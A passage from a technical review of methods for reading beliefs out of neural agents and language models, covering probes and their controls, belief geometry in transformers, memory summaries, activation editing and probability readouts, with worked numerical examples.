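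They then added variables that had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the hidden state held more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. A probe for an irrelevant fact may therefore fail even on a competent agent. With four irrelevant variables, however, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. This means that bit counts for different questions are not directly comparable.

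Network size also matters. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compares two accounts of how animals predict reward when they cannot see everything. In the first, the animal computes a Bayesian belief and then uses it to estimate value. In the second, a recurrent network trained only to estimate value learns its own memory.

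The network's reward prediction errors resembled those found in animal experiments, and its memory encoded beliefs only if it had enough units. A small network could therefore estimate value without encoding beliefs, in which case an evaluator who probed it for a posterior would not find one.

More recently, *Echo of Bayes* (2025) probed trained recurrent networks in two environments where the experimenters knew the true state and the agents did not. In both, the probes reconstructed belief distributions close to the correct ones. This goes further than a count of bits because it recovers the probabilities themselves.

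### Belief geometry

Most language models are transformers, which process a sequence in parallel through a stack of layers instead of updating one running memory. At each position, a list of numbers called the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol encodes beliefs in its residual stream.

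Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences generated by a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each observed symbol moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

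The researchers ran several controls because a flexible probe might produce an attractive picture from anything. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

A second process shows why a network that predicts one symbol at a time must track more than the next symbol's probability. The process repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network that did not retain the first bit could not predict the third. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give identical predictions for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the distances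 between pairs of these beliefs closely matched the distances between their decoded versions (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-symbol predictions matched the decoded distances much less closely (R² = 0.31).

No single layer contained the full set of beliefs for this process, and the probe worked only when it read all the layers together. An evaluator who probed only the final layer, a reasonable choice after the Mess3 result, would have concluded that the transformer did not hold the belief.

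*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* explains why layers can disagree. In that paper, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with one layer, which first combines information from different positions (attention) and then processes each position separately. Midway through, the residual stream contained a different fractal from the correct one. It closely matched a simplified update that starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each past symbol:

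simplified belief = prior + Σ (belief given that symbol alone − prior)

The second half of the layer then bent this shape into the correct posterior.

For the tiger problem, the simplified formula gives 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 after one sound from the left, which is correct. After two it gives 1.20, which is not a probability. After left, right, left it gives 0.85 again. This intermediate number depends only on the count of left sounds minus right sounds, so the correct belief can be computed from it, but the two are not always equal. Two evaluators who probed the same network at different depths could therefore report different beliefs, even if both fitted their probes correctly.

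A network modelling a larger world could track every combination of facts, or hold separate beliefs about each part of that world. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes that ran side by side. Joint beliefs about all five processes vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each process need only 10 in total. The trained network used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the researchers made the processes inseparably dependent on one another, the network still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training.

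Separate beliefs about each fact lose information about how the facts are correlated. Suppose there are two pairs of doors with a tiger behind one door in each pair, and the two tigers are always on the same side. Before hearing any sound, an ideal reasoner gives "both on the left" a probability of 0.5. An agent that tracks each tiger separately gives 0.5 to each tiger being on the left, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both. Probing its beliefs about one tiger at a time would not reveal this error.

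### Does the geometry depend on the architecture?

Comparing agents would be much easier if every architecture encoded beliefs in the same way. In 2024, Shai and colleagues described their result as independent of architecture, but they had tested only transformers. The evidence they cited for recurrent networks was a hackathon submission.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks on the same three processes. They fitted a linear probe to each network, using all its layers together. For the transformers and LSTMs, they checked whether the angles between the decoded beliefs were correct, and R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on all three processes. Untrained networks gave poor fits, so the probe's many inputs alone don't explain the result.

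No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the sequences from two of the processes. Their smallest models use mathematics from quantum theory or generalisations of it, so the decoded "beliefs" were not probabilities of ordinary states. The decoded vector still determines the probability of every future sequence, but none of its entries represents a state such as "the tiger is on the left". Even for ordinary processes, Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by asking about future observations. Otherwise, the evaluator must state which set of hidden states the probe is supposed to recover.

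Riechers and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each network, always with the ideal beliefs as the target. This showed that each network contains the ideal beliefs in some linear form, but not that different architectures encode them in the same way, so a probe fitted to a transformer might not work on an LSTM. The results also don't show that the readouts from two networks with different mistaken beliefs would correctly reflect the difference. All the networks had learned to predict well, and the fit improved as prediction improved, so good networks resembled one another partly because they had converged on the same right answers.

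Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, found large differences between architectures on a harder version of the task. Each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and began with a description of that model's probabilities. A small transformer's outputs matched the ideal predictions almost exactly, as did those of Mamba, a newer recurrent design that selects what to store based on the input. The LSTM failed, although it had 4.77 million parameters compared with the transformer's 2.68 million. It could accumulate evidence about a fixed fact but could not track a changing state.

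The disagreement probably arises because Riechers and colleagues trained each network on one process, so its weights could contain the update rule for that process. Agarwal and colleagues instead required the network to read a new rule at the start of each sequence and apply it. Architecture matters more when an agent has to work out how to update its beliefs as it goes, as language-model agents do whenever a prompt describes an unfamiliar task.

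Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured entropy, the overall uncertainty in a prediction. A belief of 0.85 in "left" has the same entropy as a belief of 0.85 in "right", so a network that swapped the doors would still get a perfect score. They therefore also compared the transformer's full predictions with the ideal ones, and these matched too.

This work does not establish how agents trained on reward encode beliefs. Training a network to predict observations favors keeping information about everything that affects them, whereas Lambrechts and colleagues found that a network learning Q-values loses information about whatever does not affect the reward. A transformer trained on text and a recurrent agent trained on reward could differ simply because of their training objectives.

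### A planted variable in ordinary text

All these sequence experiments used artificial symbols. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind English, so there is no reference posterior for ordinary text. Jerpelea (2026) avoided this problem in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a hidden variable to the text.

A language model with about 2 billion parameters wrote the documents. At each token (a word or piece of a word), Jerpelea pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours in a circular ordering of the eight. The result looked like normal text, but Jerpelea knew which direction was active at every token. A smaller transformer, the student, learned to predict this text, training on about 102 million tokens of it and no other data.

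The reference posterior came from an ideal observer that was given the ring and the exact probability the writer assigned to each token under each direction. Jerpelea fitted linear probes from the student's layers to this posterior. The best layer's probe had an R² of 0.49. Its most probable direction was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

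As a control, a second student learned from text in which the hidden variable jumped to any of the other seven directions. It had never seen the ring, but a probe on the same test documents still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the first student's score therefore comes from recognising the eight directions from recent words, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that it used the ring to anticipate what came next. Jerpelea also compared the two students on just the opening stretch of each document, before the variable had moved, where the ring is no help. Their scores there were indistinguishable, which supports this interpretation. For a third student, trained on text with no planted variable, the probe had a low R² but still identified the direction more often than chance, because the directions correspond to features of normal writing.

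Jerpelea also averaged the student's activations for each of the eight directions and found that the averages formed a ring. The ring was partly an artifact, because activations just after a move still carry traces of the neighbouring direction. When Jerpelea used only the opening stretches, the ring was no longer the dominant pattern, but the true order of the directions still fitted best out of all 2,520 possible ring orders.

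The gap between 57.7% and 76.2% has several possible causes. The student may have forgotten evidence or used it badly. It may never have learned the writer's exact probabilities, which the ideal observer was given. And the probe predicted probabilities with a linear formula, which would lose some accuracy even on a student that stored perfect log-odds.

### Memory in words

Some language-model agents keep a memory that anyone can read. Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle well, so the agent writes a summary after each step and discards the history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs that such an agent could have. These are P(s | h), the probability of state s given the full history h, and P(s | m), the probability given only the summary m. A summary written from the history cannot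 contain more information about the state than the history does.

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) built agents in which a language model rewrites a "belief state" in plain language at each step, using its previous belief state and the latest observation. The model then chooses an action from the new belief state alone. The team tested three models on five tasks, including the word game Wordle and the code-breaking game Mastermind, and compared them with the same models given the full history.

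Performance fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The readable memories helped explain the drop. Models sometimes reasoned badly about a new observation, for example by assuming that a secret code could not contain repeated characters, and sometimes recorded events that had never happened. These errors carried over into later belief states, whereas a model with the full history could go back and correct itself.

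Lidayan and colleagues also had the models write belief states while keeping the full history. These agents generally did better than those that relied on the belief state alone, which suggests that losing the history, rather than writing the belief state, hurt performance.

An evaluator needs a rule for converting the words of a readable summary to probabilities, because "It is probably on the left" could mean 0.6 or 0.95. Liu and colleagues instead measure belief entropy, which is easier. They ask the model what progress its memory shows and what information is still missing, and then average the model's uncertainty over each token of its answer. On long question-answering tasks, agents whose belief entropy fell more were more often right (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.684). Choosing the lowest-entropy attempt out of five also improved accuracy.

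Low entropy means only that the answer is definite. A summary that falsely recorded ten sounds from the left would also produce a very definite answer. Entropy can also be high when the model is sure of the facts but could phrase them in many ways, and Liu and colleagues include a component for this variation in their formula. So although belief entropy is useful for training a memory, it can't replace a belief readout.

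### Forgetting and bad inference

Suppose three agents hear left, left, right, left. The full history supports a belief of 0.970. Two agents always record only the latest sound, and the other records the counts:

| Agent's summary | Stated belief | Posterior given full history | Posterior given summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The last sound came from the left" | 0.850 | 0.970 | 0.850 |
| "Three from the left, one from the right" | 0.750 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
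| "The last sound came from the left" | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.850 |

The agent that states 0.850 has forgotten three sounds, but its answer is correct given the one it remembers. The agent that states 0.750 remembers every sound but gives the wrong answer, apparently because it treats the share of sounds from the left as the probability. The agent that states 0.970 is too confident given what it remembers, and its answer matches the full-history posterior only by chance. An evaluator who uses that posterior as the reference would rank this agent first, while one who uses the posterior given the summary would rank the agent that states 0.850 first.

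Over many histories, squared error separates the two faults exactly. If b is the full-history posterior, b_m the posterior given the memory, and q the agent's belief, then

average of (b − q)² = average of (b − b_m)² + average of (b_m − q)²

The first term on the right measures forgetting and the second measures bad inference. For example, suppose an agent hears two sounds, remembers only the last, and always gives 0.70 to the side it came from. The first term is 0.042 and the second is 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of about 0.064. Better inference could remove only the second term, about a third of the error.

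Calculating b_m requires deciding whether to account for false memories. Suppose an agent hears one sound but writes down the wrong side 10% of the time. If we assume the note is correct, a note of "left" supports a belief of 0.85. Accounting for the error rate lowers this to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. An agent that trusts its notes completely is overconfident by the stricter reference of 0.78, but by the more lenient reference of 0.85 it reasons soundly and has a bad memory.

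Lidayan and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they trained a model to write better belief states in a game of guessing a three-character code. The full history determines which characters are still possible at each position, so they rewarded belief states that listed exactly those characters. They stopped grading an episode after the first mistake, because later belief states might be wrong only because they relied on an earlier one. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9.0 wrong guesses per game, compared with 10.8 without the grading and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history.

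The same distinction between forgetting and bad inference applies to hidden states, but a probe can measure only forgetting. A flexible probe returns the probability of the environment's state given the agent's hidden state, so the distance between that probability and the full-history posterior measures how much the agent has forgotten. The probe cannot detect bad inference by the agent, because the probe performs the inference itself.

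## Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can return correct beliefs for a network that never formed any, because the probe does inference of its own. Suppose a recurrent network in the tiger problem stores the last two sounds as separate numbers, +1 for left and −1 for right, and never combines them. A logistic probe can add the numbers, multiply the total by 1.735 and convert the resulting log-odds into a probability. After two sounds from the left, it returns a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left, but the probe has done all the updating. Restricting the probe to a linear formula does not prevent this, because adding up evidence is a linear operation.

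The training labels can also make the probe return a belief that the agent does not hold. The evaluator calculates the labels from the true accuracy of the sounds, so the probe learns the multiplier 1.735. It would return 0.970 even for the agent that takes the sounds to be only 70% accurate, although that agent's multiplier is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 and its belief is 0.845.

Sometimes the input alone is enough. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. In three versions of the task, the symbols revealed the hidden state easily, moderately or barely. The trained networks predicted almost as well as an ideal observer, and a linear probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. X then fitted the same kind of probe to an identical transformer with random weights,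 and to a plain list of the last four symbols. The table gives each probe's error, measured as its divergence from the ideal belief:

| How well the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easily | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference to the probe scores. A network with random weights passes recent symbols along in scrambled form, and a linear probe can often unscramble them. The trained networks must have used the evidence well, since their predictions were nearly ideal, but the probe scores do not show it. The outcome of this control depends on the task, as Riechers and colleagues got poor fits from untrained networks on their processes.

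### Controls for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

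A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, control accuracy fell to 80.6%, while real accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

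For an agent, a random-label control should also account for time. Beliefs in the tiger problem tend to become more extreme as an episode goes on, so a probe for confidence could score well by decoding the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they had found more than position.

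*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because of its control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag. The paper objects that this task is fairly trivial and unlike real language, and that a pure memoriser solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This measure penalises memorisation and needs less tuning of the probe.

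The other controls address different explanations for a high score:

| Control | What the evaluator does | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control task | Trains the same probe on random labels | The probe memorised its answers | The probe computed the belief from stored evidence |
| Untrained network | Probes the same architecture with random weights | The architecture passes enough of the input through by itself | The agent ignores what it learned to encode |
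| Input-only baseline | Trains the probe on the raw input | The answer was just as easy to read from the input | The agent ignores the information |
| Limit on capacity | Restricts the probe's size or formula | The probe did a complicated calculation | The probe did a simple one, such as adding two sounds |

An input-only baseline is informative only if the probe is limited. The full history contains everything the agent could know, so an unlimited probe reading the history would always do at least as well as one reading the network.

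Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined several of these precautions in a study of a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their smallest probes had 160 parameters each and predicted, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it or push a box off it. These probes far outperformed probes on the raw board. The labels came from the agent's later actions, not the correct solution, so the probes could recover a bad plan. Evaluators can rarely use an agent's later actions to label its beliefs about the world.

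A control can't show whether a probe detects the label or something else if the two always coincide. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that identified with 100% accuracy whether a model was given a deductive, inductive or abductive problem. Each type came from a different dataset. When they removed from the activations whatever the dataset, number of options and answer length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the probe had detected only format. But since each dataset contained only one type of problem, removing what the dataset predicted also removed what the type predicted, so accuracy would have fallen even if the model represented both.

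### Bias between architectures

A linear probe has a weight for every number it reads, so a probe on a network with a larger hidden state is more powerful. With 500 training examples, a probe that reads 512 numbers can usually fit even random labels, while one that reads 64 usually cannot. Running control tasks on both networks would reveal the difference.

Even within one network, accuracy and selectivity can rank representations differently. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the part of speech.

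The best layer to read from varies between models, so using the same layer for every model does not solve the problem. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), information about whether an answer is correct is easiest to decode from the final layer in the GPT-2 family, but 46 to 75% of the way through larger models. The best layer also depends on what is being decoded. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) looked for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On its harder test, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead improved the score by 0.9 to 6.0 points out of 100.

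Choosing the best layer for each model is fairer, but only if the evaluator makes the choice on separate data. If all layers of two networks are equally good and each measurement has an independent random error of about 2 points, the best of 12 layers will look about 3.3 points better than it is, and the best of 48 about 4.5. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this bias in six networks that process brain recordings. Picking the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and in 9 of 36 cases it changed whether the chosen layer beat the output layer.

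*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve evenly spaced layers in each model and chooses among them on held-out data, so deeper models don't get more layers to choose from. Choosing on the test data would have added only 0.001 to 0.019 to its scores. An evaluator can also check whether a ranking stays the same with a different probe, as *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) did for seven sentence encoders across several classifiers and training sizes.

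A recurrent agent has one hidden state per step, so it has no exact counterpart to token position. A language model may write more than a thousand tokens before one action, and each token has its own activations. An evaluator comparing the two has to decide which token corresponds to the recurrent agent's step.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how well a language model's actions fit the information in its activations. In a fixed maze, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. For each of its 3,194 decisions over 200 trajectories, they compared the action it chose after reasoning with the one it gave when they forced an immediate answer.

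They trained separate probes for the model's cell, the key and the door, reading the last three tokens before each answer. They then combined the three outputs into one probability distribution over the maze's 142 valid states. To estimate the model's preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that the model chooses among the four moves by a softmax over the values of the resulting states. They fitted separate values before and after reasoning.

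The regret of an action is the value it gives up relative to the best action. If V(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and E is an average over the decoded belief, Okcu and colleagues split the expected regret of the chosen action into two parts:

belief-action gap R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen)]

value of information I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

R is what the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its belief. I is what it would gain by learning the true state before choosing. For example, suppose an agent on the last turn of the tiger problem believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and opens the right door. That action has an expected reward of −6.5, while listening has a reward of −1, so R is 5.5. With perfect information the agent could always earn 10, so I is 11 and the total regret is 16.5.

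| Average over | All decisions, before → after reasoning | States held out from probe training, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Entropy of decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

The gap shrank, but the decoded belief became less certain, and the probe's exact location accuracy on held-out states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the estimate of the state.

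However, the prompt always showed the whole maze, so an ideal reasoner would have had no uncertainty. The entropy may therefore reflect the probe's limitations rather than uncertainty in the model. On a matched set of 15 states, the model's own reports about whether neighbouring cells were blocked were always correct, while the probes were right between 73 and 100% of the time, depending on the direction and when the reading was taken. The model's position also hardly needs to be encoded in the last few tokens of a long chain of reasoning. In a subset of 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and the prompt remained available throughout.

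The averages over all decisions also include states that the probes had trained on. At 2,465 decisions, the probes got the cell, key and door right both before and after reasoning. They located the model correctly after reasoning at only 13.1% of held-out decisions (about 100 of 762), so nearly all of the 2,465 must come from training states. The probes had probably memorised those states, which would explain why the entropy is so much lower there.

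A blurred probe can shrink the measured gap even if the agent does not change. Suppose an agent knows it is in cell 1, where going up is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, but it goes left. The true gap is 1. If the probe gives half its probability to cell 2, where the values are reversed, both moves have an expected value of 0.5. The measured gap is then 0, and the measured value of information rises from 0 to 0.5. The published averages move in the same directions. Held-out states, where the decoded beliefs are most uncertain, also have smaller gaps than the full set both before and after reasoning.

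The inferred values are another weak point. On held-out states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing at random among four moves would give 25%, and always guessing the most common move might do better, since the forced answers were unevenly distributed. When the values predict actions this poorly, a large gap may only mean that the evaluator has misjudged the model's values. The gap also tends to fall as the fit improves, because the fitting procedure gives high values to the actions the model took. Part of the drop from 0.467 to 0.268 could come from the better fit after reasoning.

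In a related experiment, Okcu and colleagues used optimal actions instead of the model's own as training labels, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. They infer that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But the fitted values may have computed that ordering from position, just as the probe in the tiger example computed a belief from two stored sounds.

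The best evidence for a gap between the information present and the information used comes from results that use neither the probes nor the inferred values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose that direction. In a larger set, its preferred action changed from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six of its reports about its surroundings stayed correct. Okcu and colleagues obtained the reports in separate runs, so the model may have worked out the answers only when asked.

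### Changing the activations

An evaluator can test more directly whether an agent uses an encoded belief by altering the belief and checking whether the agent's action changes, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example. A random change of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance might alter the action.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used this test on two models that recommend flights. The models had to infer what a user cared about, such as price or number of stops, from the user's earlier choices. Both were fine-tuned from the same Gemma-2 9B model, one on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices.

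Using probes, the researchers found beliefs about the user in both models, though the beliefs were less accurate in the model trained on true choices. They then blended in activations typical of a strong preference and checked whether each recommendation changed exactly when the new belief implied it should. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the model trained on true choices scored 0.52, where chance is 0.5. An evaluator who relied only on probes would have found beliefs in both models and missed this difference in how the models use them. The score of the model trained on true choices rose to 0.61 when the researchers gave it activations from the Bayesian-trained model, so it does make some use of beliefs.

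Okcu and colleagues got much weaker results from editing activations. They edited the last 12 or fewer tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations in that window with those from another decision produced the other decision's action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Changing the text was far more effective. A single sentence claiming that the runner-up move was correct switched the model's preference in every case where the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

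Despite these failures, the model may have used the information at that site. Tsvilodub and colleagues also saw no effect when they edited one token at one layer, and succeeded only with an edit that covered eight layers and about 33 tokens. A model can store the same information in several places, or read it again from earlier text that the edit leaves intact. Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction known to work on gpt-oss-20b, so they could not check that their method could succeed. Their edits also targeted the action, not the model's encoded position, so they did not directly test whether the model uses its belief about where it is.

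An edit can also fail because the task calls for similar predictions in every state. In a version of the task where the symbols barely revealed the state, X replaced activations with the average for a chosen state. The outputs ended up almost equally far from the intended prediction whether he used the right state's average (0.0223) or a wrong one (0.0228). All four states produce similar symbols in that version, so even a network that relied on its belief would show only a small effect.

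### Value gradients instead of beliefs

A successful edit shows that the network uses the information the evaluator changed, but that information may not be a belief. A direction that seems to encode "the tiger is on the left" might instead encode "opening the door on the right leads to a reward". Leeftink and colleagues interpret hidden states as value gradients, which is closer to the second reading, although they call the value and belief interpretations "nested rather than opposed".

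The relationship between belief and gradient is exact when the world changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the loss grows with the square of the error. The ideal hidden state can then be h = Px̂, where x̂ is the average position under the agent's belief and P depends on the loss. Suppose two agents both estimate a position of 2, but P is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Their hidden states are 6 and 3, so a probe fitted to the first agent would return 1 for the second instead of 2. The hidden state also contains only the average, so an evaluator would need another source for the spread of the belief before reporting a probability.

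Leeftink and colleagues tested their interpretation on agents that had to bring a simulated system to rest, using six types of recurrent cell with 64 hidden units each. They asked whether the hidden state predicted the value gradient better than a linear formula given the true state. For agents trained on reward alone, only the S6 hidden state clearly did, with an R² 0.049 above the formula's. The LSTM's R² was 0.140 below the formula's, and the other four were close to it. The true state was also decodable from all six, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.96.

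When the researchers added a training objective that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient, every type except the LRU clearly exceeded the ceiling. The value-gradient account therefore has better support for agents trained to fit it than for ordinary reward-trained agents. Even S6's advantage has another possible explanation. The ceiling allows only a linear formula, so a hidden state that encoded the position in a suitable nonlinear form could exceed it without representing value.

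## Probabilities obtained from language models

With language models, an evaluator can use simpler methods than probes. The evaluator can compute the probability the model assigns to an answer's text, ask the model whether an answer is true, ask it to state a probability, or repeat the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. These methods often give different results for the same model and question.

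### Token probability

To find the token probability of an answer, an evaluator gives the model a question, looks up the probability it assigns to each token of the answer in turn, and multiplies them together. Suppose a prompt describes the tiger problem and one sound from the left, and asks where the tiger is. The model might assign these probabilities to five complete answers, treating each word as one token:

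| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Left" | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| "The left" | 0.20 | 0.447 |
| "Behind the left door" | 0.15 | 0.622 |
| "Right" | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| "The right" | 0.05 | 0.224 |

An evaluator who looks up only the probability of "Left" reports 0.50. One who adds up the probabilities of all three ways of saying "left" reports 0.85. One who counts only the one-word answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 reports 0.50/0.60 ≈ 0.83.

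An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Many evaluators correct for this with a length-normalised score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here the correction puts "Behind the left door" above "Left", although the model is more likely to write "Left". The five scores also sum to 1.89, so they are no longer probabilities.

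*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) avoided the problem of synonyms by listing the possible answers in the prompt with a letter for each, so that every answer was a single token. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated.

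### Probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a readout called P(True). The model proposes an answer. The evaluator then shows the model the question and that answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". The reply is "True" or "False" however the proposed answer is worded, so synonyms no longer split the probability.

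The probability a model gives that a proposed answer is correct depends on how the evaluator presents the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to find their own answers plausible, and that they judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their other attempts. The models were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's, and the models were more confident when it was presented as their own.

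The name "P(True)" can also refer to different procedures. Researchers who cannot see token probabilities sometimes estimate P(True) by sampling many true-or-false replies or by asking the model to state the probability as a number.

### Verbalised probability

To get a verbalised probability, the evaluator asks the model for a number and extracts it from the reply. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asks for a best guess and, in the same reply, the probability from 0.0 to 1.0 that the guess is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 in a separate request and forbids reasoning. Its prompt defines 70 as "moderately confident". A model that follows this definition may use 70 differently from one that takes it to mean a 70% probability.

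Tian and colleagues also had models choose from phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost no chance", then converted the phrases to numbers in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase meant to them. The other used the model's accuracy on past questions where it had chosen that phrase. If a model is right 60% of the time when it says "Almost certain", the second method records 0.60, which reflects the model's track record rather than the confidence it expressed.

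### Sampling frequency

An evaluator measures a sampling frequency by asking the same question repeatedly and recording how often the model gives a particular answer. The result depends on the sampling temperature T, because the odds between two answers are raised to the power 1/T. If a model assigns 0.85 to "left" and 0.15 to "right", the share of "left" answers approaches 0.85 at a temperature of 1, 0.970 at 0.5 and 0.704 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model always answers "left". Small samples also add noise. With ten answers and a true share of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.11.

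A more basic problem is that always giving the most probable answer is often the best policy. If a model believes "left" with probability 0.85, it will be right most often by always saying "left", which makes the sampling frequency of "left" 1. Tian and colleagues note that training on human feedback encourages a model to concentrate its probability on preferred answers in this way.

Reasoning before the answer affects all four readouts, and token probability most directly. Suppose 85% of a model's chains of reasoning conclude that the tiger is on the left, and the model nearly always gives the answer it reached. The token probability of "left" is then close to 1 after those chains and close to 0 after the rest. Only an average over many chains is near 0.85.

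The same number can therefore come from many different procedures:

| Readout | Choices that can change the number |
| --- | --- |
| Token probability | The text before the answer; free text or lettered options; length normalisation; which wordings count as one answer; whether the model has already reasoned |
| P(True) | Who supplied the answer and how it is worded; whether the model sees other candidates; worked examples; whether the model reasons before judging |
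| Verbalised probability | The scale or list of phrases; one guess or several; whether the number comes with the answer or later; whether the model reasons; how the program finds the number |
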